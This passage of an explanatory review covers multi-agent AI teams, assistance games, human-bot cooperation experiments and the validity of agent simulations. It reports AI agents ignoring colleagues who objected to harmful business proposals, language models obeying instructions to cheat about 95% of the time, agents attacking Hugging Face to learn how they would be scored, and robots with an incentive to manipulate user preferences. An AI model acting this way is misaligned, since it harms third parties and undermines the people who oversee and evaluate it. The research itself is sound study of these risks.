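Poor coordination could still explain the results of Shen and colleagues, even though their teams scored higher on business goals, because a mistake in the software tasks can raise the business score. A faulty sepsis program that sends every patient home misses every case but costs only $500 per patient, which earns a perfect business score. The reversed ranking code also attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's program.

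Much of the sepsis gap looks like a failure of this kind. In many runs nobody tested the assembled program, which a careful engineer would do even without any moral concern. For Mythos Preview, a group chat alone recovered 54 of the 59 points. A chat didn't help Opus 4.6 at all, but a safety lead closed its gap completely, so that model's gap seems to have come from a lack of responsibility.

The consultancy is better evidence of misaligned conduct. Its proposals were coherent, human raters judged the effects the proposals would have if carried out, and some agents stopped writing to colleagues who objected. The evidence is strongest for Opus 4.1, an older model. The gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5, but Srinivasan and colleagues found a gap of 0.8 to 0.95 points out of 7 with the later Opus 4.7 when the prompts put business first.

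Which remedy will work depends partly on the cause. *Global Coherence* (2026) studies cases in which a team is wrong even though every agent in it is right, and reports that these failures disappeared once an agent was responsible for the missing information. Similarly, an agent responsible for testing the whole sepsis program could catch its faults. The lending proposal would pass any such test because it does what the client asked. Stopping it requires an agent that objects to the plan and has the power to block it.

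## Groups that mix humans and artificial agents

In a group of people and programs, the programs aren't given the people's preferences in advance, and the people change their behaviour in response to the programs.

### One person and one robot

The smallest mixed group has one person and one robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this group as a game, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, described by a parameter θ. The person knows θ, while the robot starts out knowing only how likely each value is and learns more from what she does. The robot learns what she wants without coming to want it for itself, so if it sees her make coffee every morning, it should bring her coffee rather than try to get some for itself.

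An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals by assuming she does what is best for her at each moment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that acting this way is often a poor way for her to teach a robot her goals. In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and the robot considers every value equally likely. She first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

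Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes that she picks whatever is worth most to her at once:

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot infers | The robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. More generally, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is always worth 51, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

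Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who steered a robot around a grid to show it which places they valued. The robot learned their preferences better when they chose a route to teach it than when they went straight to the best spot. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later found a much faster way to solve such games that no longer assumes the person is rational. In their larger problems, the person also acted in ways that taught the robot.

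The best solution requires the human and the robot to agree on their strategies beforehand, but nobody can program the human to follow hers. If she teaches while the robot takes her actions literally, or the reverse, the robot may draw the wrong conclusion about what she wants.

### Several people sharing one robot

When a robot assists a single person, neither has a reason to mislead the other. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that this changes when several people share a robot. The robot might try to maximise the sum of their rewards, but each person cares about her own, so she may gain by misrepresenting her preferences.

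Take the ten residents who share a heating controller, of whom five want 18 degrees, three want 20 and two want 22. Suppose the controller learns from the temperature each resident sets and uses the mean, which is 19.4. If the others are honest, a resident who wants 22 can get exactly that by setting her dial to 48:

her setting = (number of residents × the temperature she wants) − (sum of the others' settings)

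Fickinger and colleagues apply the same idea to a robot that learns from demonstrations. A strategic person gives whatever demonstration brings the average of all the demonstrations closest to what she wants. They also show that a computer can find such a demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection against this strategy.

A theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s makes the problem hard to avoid. Loosely stated, any method of collective choice that never rewards strategic behaviour must allow only two outcomes, let one person decide, or pick at random between methods of these two kinds. There are exceptions when preferences have a simple structure. If every resident prefers temperatures closer to her ideal, the controller can use the median of the requested temperatures, because someone who wants a temperature above the median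 can't raise it by asking for a higher one. But preferences about a robot's whole behaviour are rarely that simple.

In a follow-up paper subtitled *Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give the real example of Tay, a chatbot that learned from the messages people sent it. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages.

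They propose learning from actions that have consequences for the people who take them. A resident who has to live at 48 degrees for a week is less likely to set her dial there. They calculate the benefit for a vote among three people with three options, where each voter's values for the options add up to 1 and ties are broken at random. A voter can gain by lying only when the other two split between her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, all three options tie and her expected value is 1/3. If she votes for her second choice, it wins, so lying benefits her when she values that option at more than 1/3. This is true for a third of all possible preferences.

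Suppose she also has to experience the option she votes for, and that this matters to her as much as the group's decision. Lying then benefits her only if twice the value of her second choice exceeds the value of her first choice plus 1/3. This is true for only a ninth of possible preferences.

Honest demonstrations can still leave out what the robot needs to know. If three friends each love a different film and all quite like a fourth, watching what each one chooses alone will never show that they all like the fourth. The first paper therefore proposes a robot that sometimes refuses to repeat a person's earlier choice, which gives people a reason to reveal their second and third choices.

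### Bots that help people coordinate

In these models, people calculate perfectly or make mistakes of a known kind. Experiments with real people have given less tidy results. For *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people online to solve a coordination problem. In each session, 20 players in a network each chose one of three colours and could see only their direct neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two neighbours had the same colour, and everyone earned more for a faster solution.

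Groups often got stuck with a conflict unresolved because every player had already picked the colour least common among their neighbours. To resolve it, someone had to choose a colour that temporarily created more conflicts.

In most sessions, three simple bots replaced three of the people. Each bot picked a colour at random 0, 10 or 30 percent of the time, and otherwise picked the colour least common among its neighbours. The researchers placed the bots at the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones.

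Groups made up only of people solved 20 of 30 networks, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. When bots held the best-connected positions and acted at random 10 percent of the time, groups solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103.1 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of bot position and randomness differed significantly from the human-only groups.

This is one success among nine comparisons. Its p-value of 0.015 misses the usual threshold for nine tests, about 0.006, although it falls to 0.005 after an adjustment for the difficulty of each network. A result in the supplement also complicates this finding. When the bots that behaved most randomly were in the least-connected positions, the median time was only 70.6 seconds, although those groups solved just 14 of 20 networks.

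The successful bots also changed how people played with each other. Well-connected people became more willing to try a colour that looked wrong, while people at the edges of the network became less willing. Unresolved conflicts between humans became shorter. Bots that never acted at random made people more rigid. But the more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours.

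The players in these sessions didn't know about the bots. In another experiment, 340 people saw which of their neighbours were bots, and the typical solution time rose from 103.1 to 153.4 seconds. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 20 sessions in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real slowdown.

### Artificial partners in social dilemmas

Everyone in the colouring game wanted the same outcome, but in a social dilemma people can exploit a machine. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites several studies in which people cooperated less when they knew their partner was a machine. In one of them, people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human but felt less guilty about taking advantage of it.

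Anwar and Georgalos tested whether conversation helps. In a laboratory, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or another person. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points and mutual defection earned each 17. If only one player defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. After every round there was an 80 percent chance of another.

| Partner | Conversation | Rounds in which people cooperated |
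|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 49% |
| AI | Once, before the first round | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | About 77% |

The repetition helps explain why one conversation was enough. A player in a pair that always cooperates can expect 150 points from a game. A player who defects in the first round, and whose partner then defects for the rest of the game, can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Once each player trusts that the other will start by cooperating and will retaliate if betrayed, neither gains by defecting. The AI was also easy to trust because it cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first.

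People cooperated more with the AI, but the difference was only marginally significant and was no longer detectable in the last three games. The experiment also had no human pairs without conversation, so it doesn't show whether people who can't talk would treat an AI worse than a person.

People seemed to play differently against humans and the AI, even when they cooperated at similar rates with both. When they could talk before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat against a human and unconditional cooperation against the AI. Anwar and Georgalos caution that such strategies are hard to tell apart when few people defect. If the difference is real, people who get used to a friendly AI could be easy to exploit when they meet an agent that works for somebody else.

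In larger groups, people may barely react to a machine. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people and one bot play ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player had 100 tokens per round to keep or put into a common pot, which grew by half before the four players shared it equally, so each contributed token returned only 0.375 tokens to its owner. Some groups believed the bot was human and others knew it was an AI.

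Among the 236 participants, the label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens. The bot's strategy also made little difference, whether it gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average. People mostly responded to the group's last total and their own previous contribution. They never saw who had given what, so they couldn't single out the bot for blame or exploitation.

Bots can also change who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people play a public goods game in 64 networks. Cooperation in such groups usually declines, but when bots intervened in people's choice of partners, it rose from 60.4 to 79.4 percent. This worked better than the other strategies they tried, including adding bots as players.

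People may not know when a machine is deciding. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants could secretly hand their decisions to a language model, and they did so about 41 percent of the time. Their partners' uncertainty about whether a machine was deciding did not reduce payoffs. Anwar and Georgalos list this paper among studies in which people cooperated less when they knew they faced an AI. Requiring agents to identify themselves would let people judge whom they are dealing with, but it could make people less cooperative in settings like these.

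### Delegating a choice to an agent

People can also send an agent to play for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a game about avoiding a shared loss. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group collects 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 percent chance that they all lose it. An equal split is 2 units per player per round.

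| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents that participants chose from five types | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that participants programmed | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because a person who fixes an agent's behaviour in advance can't later give in to temptation or retaliate when others contribute too little. But eight of 12 groups of people succeeded, compared with 13 of 15 groups of agents they chose, and with such small samples the difference could easily be due to chance. Payoffs also varied more in the groups with agents.

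The mixed groups did about as well as groups made up only of people, although their agents were copies of agents from successful groups. The human players knew that their group contained agents but mostly couldn't tell which players were agents. In groups that failed, 80 percent of the people thought humans had contributed more, but the agents had contributed very slightly more.

In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) tested delegation again on 460 people in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50 percent risk of loss. As before, people who delegated contributed more often, but their groups weren't more successful. When players could choose among five amounts instead of three, 91 percent of groups that played directly reached the target, significantly more than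 groups that delegated.

The agents tended to either overshoot the target or fall short of it. With three amounts to choose from, groups that delegated collected an average of 92 units in the first game, 12 more than they needed. People who play directly can adjust as the total approaches the target. Delegating stops people from changing their minds during a game, so they can't correct the agent until the next one.

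### Asking a machine to cheat

A delegate can also put some distance between its principal and a dishonest act. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. They either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways:

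| How people reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial had seven settings and only the most accurate one counted as honest, so people could easily be classed as dishonest. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

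Written instructions did not have this effect as strongly. In the dice task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked other people. Human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though obeying would have earned them money. Four language models obeyed such instructions about 95 percent of the time in the dice task and 60 percent in a tax task where cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross.

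The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message. This is hard to apply widely because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The problem extends beyond these models. A human employee's reluctance to lie protects other people from a dishonest employer, and replacing that employee with an obedient machine removes this protection, even though the machine does exactly what its principal wants.

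Delegation made people more willing to contribute in the collective-risk game and more willing to cheat in the dice game, but the two games had different incentives. In the collective-risk game, an agent's owner loses if the group fails, so an agent that contributes generously can be in her interest. In the dice game, cheating earns her money at no cost to the other participants.

### Models of mixed populations

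These experiments last minutes, so to study what might happen over much longer periods, researchers use evolutionary models in which people gradually copy whoever does well. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) adds "Samaritan" agents to an ultimatum game between 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers. Samaritan proposers always make the high offer, and Samaritan receivers always insist on it. These agents never change their strategy, but people compare their earnings with those of another player, human or artificial, and may copy that player.

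A simple calculation shows why it matters which role the agents take. Suppose a high offer is half of the money and a low one is a tenth. A proposer who offers half always keeps half, while one who offers a tenth keeps nine tenths only if the receiver accepts. The high offer therefore earns more on average if more than four ninths of receivers reject low offers. Even if all 100 human receivers accepted anything, adding 81 Samaritan receivers would be enough to make the high offer earn more.

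Samaritan proposers give human receivers no incentive to insist on high offers. A receiver who does so gets the same from a Samaritan as one who accepts anything, and still forgoes money by rejecting low offers from human proposers. Agents that are only generous may therefore do less to spread fairness than agents that refuse unfair treatment.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models how people decide whether to delegate a task to an AI and whether to check its work. People's choices affect one another, and the outcome depends on the choices a population has already made. For instance, office workers may keep checking an AI's drafts if all their colleagues do, because anyone who stopped would stand out. If nobody checks, they may not start, because checking would make them seem slow. The paper therefore disputes the assumption that people and AI are automatically partners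 in a cooperative game, as they are in the assistance game.

### When people's values change

An assistance game treats θ as fixed, and most alignment methods also start from values people already hold. But McKinlay and colleagues describe alignment as an ongoing process and point out that autonomous agents may shape human values as well as serve them. Their review found that researchers often name this as a risk.

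There is some evidence that dealing with machines changes how people treat each other. The bots in the colouring game changed how humans played with one another, and Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Harrell and Traeger in which the effects of dealing with a bot carried over to later dealings with people. Mutzner and colleagues looked for a similar effect and didn't find one. After the public goods game, their participants played a prisoner's dilemma with another member of the group and rated how appropriate different contributions were. Neither their choices nor their ratings depended on whether they had believed the bot was a human or an AI.

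That study took an average of 17 minutes. Like the others, it measured behaviour and norms within a game. To find out whether people's values change, researchers would need to follow them for months or years and measure what they consider important in life.

If values do change, a fixed θ is a serious limitation. Suppose the robot that makes office supplies could influence what its user wants before it starts work. If she values paperclips and staples equally, the best it can do is make 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her. If it persuades her to care only about staples, it can make 90 of them, which is worth 90 by her new preferences but only 45 by her old ones. A robot that maximised her reward by her new preferences would therefore have an incentive to change them.

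A designer could tell the robot to use only the user's original preferences. But she may also change her mind for good reasons, such as discovering that paperclips damage her documents, and the robot would then keep serving a preference she has abandoned. Regularly remeasuring her preferences solves that problem but doesn't stop the robot from influencing them, because if it had persuaded her to prefer staples, she would report that she was delighted with it. Similarly, a shop's recommender could reduce its measured conflict with customers by getting them to like impulse purchases. To detect such influence, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who had never used the system.

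## What a simulation of agents can establish

Researchers simulate people partly because following real ones for years is slow and expensive. A simulation can cover thirty years of irrigation in minutes, and the researcher can change one rule at a time. But the researcher also chose the rules, so what we can learn about the world from the result depends on the simulation's purpose and how well it has been tested.

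### Possibility, explanation and prediction

The least demanding use of an agent-based model is to show that something can happen. In Schelling's model, sharply segregated neighbourhoods formed even when agents moved only if fewer than about 30 percent of their neighbours were of their own kind. This one case is enough to show that sharp segregation can arise without strong prejudice. The demonstration requires correct code but no data from any city, and it is more useful if the result holds under small changes to the set-up.

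Schelling's model can't show why any actual city is segregated. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that the model omits leading explanations such as structural racism and redlining, the practice of refusing loans in minority districts.

Explaining a known pattern takes more evidence. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and a colleague used a simulation to explain how a network of temples in Bali regulated farmers' use of irrigation water. Such a model has to match observations, and its mechanisms should plausibly exist in the real case. The modeller also needs a reason to prefer them to other mechanisms that would produce the same pattern. It helps to require the model to reproduce several patterns at once. For example, Mercuur and colleagues' value-based agents matched people's first-round play in the ultimatum game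 but not how that play changed over ten rounds.

To show that a model can predict, modellers have to test it repeatedly on data they haven't seen. Setting aside part of a known dataset is a weaker test, because a modeller who gets a poor result can adjust the model and try again. For models of public policy, *Minding morality* (Diallo, Shults and Wildman, 2020) recommends comparing the model with the real society before adding the policy, then checking whether the changes the policy causes in the model match those in real societies.

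People often mistake illustrative simulations for forecasts. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report, used a computer model to illustrate how delayed reactions to scarcity could lead to a collapse in the world's population. Many readers took it as a forecast, although the report warned that its graphs were not exact predictions. Perello-Moragues and Noriega's irrigation model could be misread in the same way. It shows that a policy can match every farmer's values and still leave some of them unhappy, but it can't predict what would happen on a particular river.

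### Calibration, sensitivity analysis and replication

Calibration means adjusting the numbers in a model until its output matches data. The more numbers a modeller can adjust, the less a good match proves, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any data even if its assumptions are wrong.

Sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions and checking whether the conclusion still holds. A complete analysis is rarely possible. The norms in Montes and Sierra's tax society contain twelve numbers, so trying ten values of each would produce a trillion combinations, and each combination would need several runs because chance affects the outcome.

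A simulation's result may also depend on an assumption that the modeller never thought about. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated agents on a grid who played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and copied whoever did best. Cooperation survived, even though the agents had no memory. But all the agents revised their strategies at the same instant, which real individuals don't do. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance let agents revise at different times, and cooperation died out. Timing can matter even when two people block each other in a corridor. If both step to the same side at once, they are still stuck, but if one moves first, both can pass.

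In a replication, someone else rewrites the model from its published description, which can expose programming errors and unstated choices. Larooij and Törnberg recall that early attempts to replicate agent-based models almost always failed, and that some published findings turned out to result from software bugs. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galán and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt political scientist Robert Axelrod's influential 1986 model of how norms evolve. They could get the opposite results by running it longer, changing some parameters slightly or replacing arbitrary assumptions. They recommend many long runs, a wide range of settings and mathematical analysis alongside the simulation.

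A result that changes with an assumption can still show modellers which facts they need to find out. Diallo and colleagues simulated a Western city with a majority and a minority group, with and without norms about who may mix with whom. They report that the norms made a significant difference. A modeller studying integration in a real city would therefore need data on its norms.

### Believable agents

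Critics of agent-based models have long complained that people don't follow a few simple rules. Language-model agents are more flexible, which is an advantage in studying rumours or persuasion, where the outcome depends on what people say to each other.

However, believable behaviour may still be inaccurate. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language-model agents to simulate people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking raters whether the agents seemed believable, and some studies used a language model as the rater. Others compared the agents with real data, but not on the behaviour that mattered for the study's question. For example, a simulation of how a social network's algorithm affects its users needs agents that share posts and react to each other as real users do. It matters little whether their posts are written in a realistic style. The review's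 search ended in March 2025, so more recent studies may do better.

Larooij and Törnberg also argue that language models make explanation harder, because nobody can inspect them the way they can inspect Schelling's rule. De Marzo and colleagues' formula for conformity partly solves this problem. It explains a group's behaviour by how a single agent responds to a majority, but that response remains unexplained.

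### The effect of a bullet list

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how much the results depend on details that most researchers would consider trivial. Two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Both had the same description, which said that they were strategic and wanted to maximise their own payoff, but the researchers wrote it as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. They ran each version 30 times. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The effect of the format varied greatly between models:

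| Model | Gap in cooperation between formats, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 |

A researcher who had tried only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format doesn't matter. Other changes had less effect. Showing GPT-5.2 agents the game's history in a different form usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 points.

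Describing the game in moral terms made the agents cooperate more. This could be realistic, since people also respond to how a situation is described. The agents also cooperated less when their character was written as a list. A person's behavior doesn't depend on how someone has written down their character, so this effect has to come from the model.

Ye and colleagues make a similar distinction in a simulated social network, where 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation exchanged posts. When the starting network had slightly more links between agents who agreed, the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46 to 54 percent. Real networks also vary in this way, so the change shows where a finding applies and doesn't count against the simulation.

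Ye and colleagues want the amount of checking to depend on the claim. A study that only suggests an idea needs modest checks, one that claims to explain a pattern needs more, and one that recommends a policy needs the most. They accept the objection that every scientific method is sensitive to something, but reply that other fields have developed standard ways of handling that sensitivity. Language models add a difficulty of their own, because companies withdraw old versions and a later researcher may be unable to repeat the original simulation.

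### Known experiments, uniform agents and expensive runs

A language model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment it is supposed to reproduce. Barrie and Törnberg raised this objection to the naming game, but it applies to any simulation supported mainly by its match to a well-known result. Neutral names for the moves, like those Tennant and colleagues used, help only if the model can't identify the game from its payoffs. A stronger test would use human data that was unpublished when the model was trained.

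Language-model agents may also vary less than people do, a concern that *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) mentions. Larooij and Törnberg write that models asked to play members of a social group often produce exaggerated stereotypes. Too little variety can change the outcome for a whole group, as an example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows. Suppose 100 people will each join a protest once enough others have joined. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which brings in the second, and eventually everyone joins. If a simulation gave all 100 agents the average requirement, about 50, it would wrongly predict that nobody joins, even though the average was accurate.

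Checking for such problems takes many runs, which are expensive. Larooij and Törnberg consider 100 agents that each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, with short messages. This takes 100,000 calls to the model, which would have cost about $100 with GPT-4.1 at June 2025 prices. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs and costs $100,000. (Their review gives half a million dollars, an arithmetic error.) The cheapest OpenAI model would have cut the cost to $5,000, but a researcher would then be studying a different model. Agents with long memories cost more because their prompts are longer.

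Most studies in the review ran their simulation only once, so they can't show whether the outcome was typical or a fluke. Flint and colleagues simulated large populations by recording a model's responses and reusing them. This saves money, but it works only when an agent can face a limited number of situations.

### Comparisons with human groups

Some studies have compared simulated groups with real ones. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which an early like or dislike on a comment influenced later votes. This also happens among human users, but the agents followed the early vote more strongly. In another study, simulated groups of political partisans made more accurate estimates after seeing their own group's average, as human groups do. A third study gave agents part of the purchase history of real Amazon customers and compared the agents' next purchases with the customers'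 later ones.

The Reddit comparison is especially useful because it found a specific difference between the agents and people. Anyone who used those agents to forecast how a rumour spreads among people would probably overestimate the herding. The result for partisan groups is encouraging but harder to interpret, because the human experiment had already been published and the model may have learned about it in training.

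### When the agents are the system under study

Behaviour that is an error in a simulation of people can be a useful finding about AI agents. If a company plans to let its own agents rate one another's work, it needs to know that they tend to follow early votes, whether or not people would do the same. Similarly, differences between model versions are a nuisance in a theory of human cooperation, but they give a developer reason to test the version it will use. Larooij and Törnberg's review covers only simulations of people and excludes work on agents that perform tasks, so its criticism of unrealistic behaviour doesn't carry over directly to the teams that Shen and colleagues or Srinivasan and colleagues tested.

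Testing such agents together also has no obvious substitute. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how researchers validate AI agents, concludes that scores from single agents can't show how a group will fail. Older methods for verifying multi-agent systems help only partly, because they rely on programs having fixed vocabularies, but language-model agents can write anything to one another. Most of the evidence on groups therefore comes from benchmarks, which can find failures but can't guarantee that a new combination of agents will be safe.

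The agents may be real, but their surroundings are simulated. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a study of simulated trade between buyers and sellers, warns that the environment partly creates the behaviour that researchers later attribute to an agent or a policy. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Suppose a marketplace tests a rule against misleading buyers. If the programs playing the sellers seldom try to mislead anyone, few buyers will be cheated and the rule will look effective whether it works or not. The outcome measure can also fail, as when Fukui's index counted a refusal in brackets as a sign of pathology. Being tested can affect agents too. Those that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score them, which they would have had no reason to do in ordinary use.

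The last difficulty is choosing what to compare a group with. A team of five agents uses more computing power than one agent, so it may do better for that reason alone. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore recommend comparing teams with strong baselines that have the same computing budget. Suppose a single agent solves 40 percent of problems and a team of five solves 70 percent. Five independent attempts by the single agent would include at least one correct answer 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), so if a reliable test can pick out that answer, the single agent would outperform the team on the same budget. Van Duijn and colleagues also recommend ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes. A team with a group chat, a safety document and a safety lead might outperform a basic team because of only one of these features, and a developer who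 tested only the full package wouldn't know which to keep.
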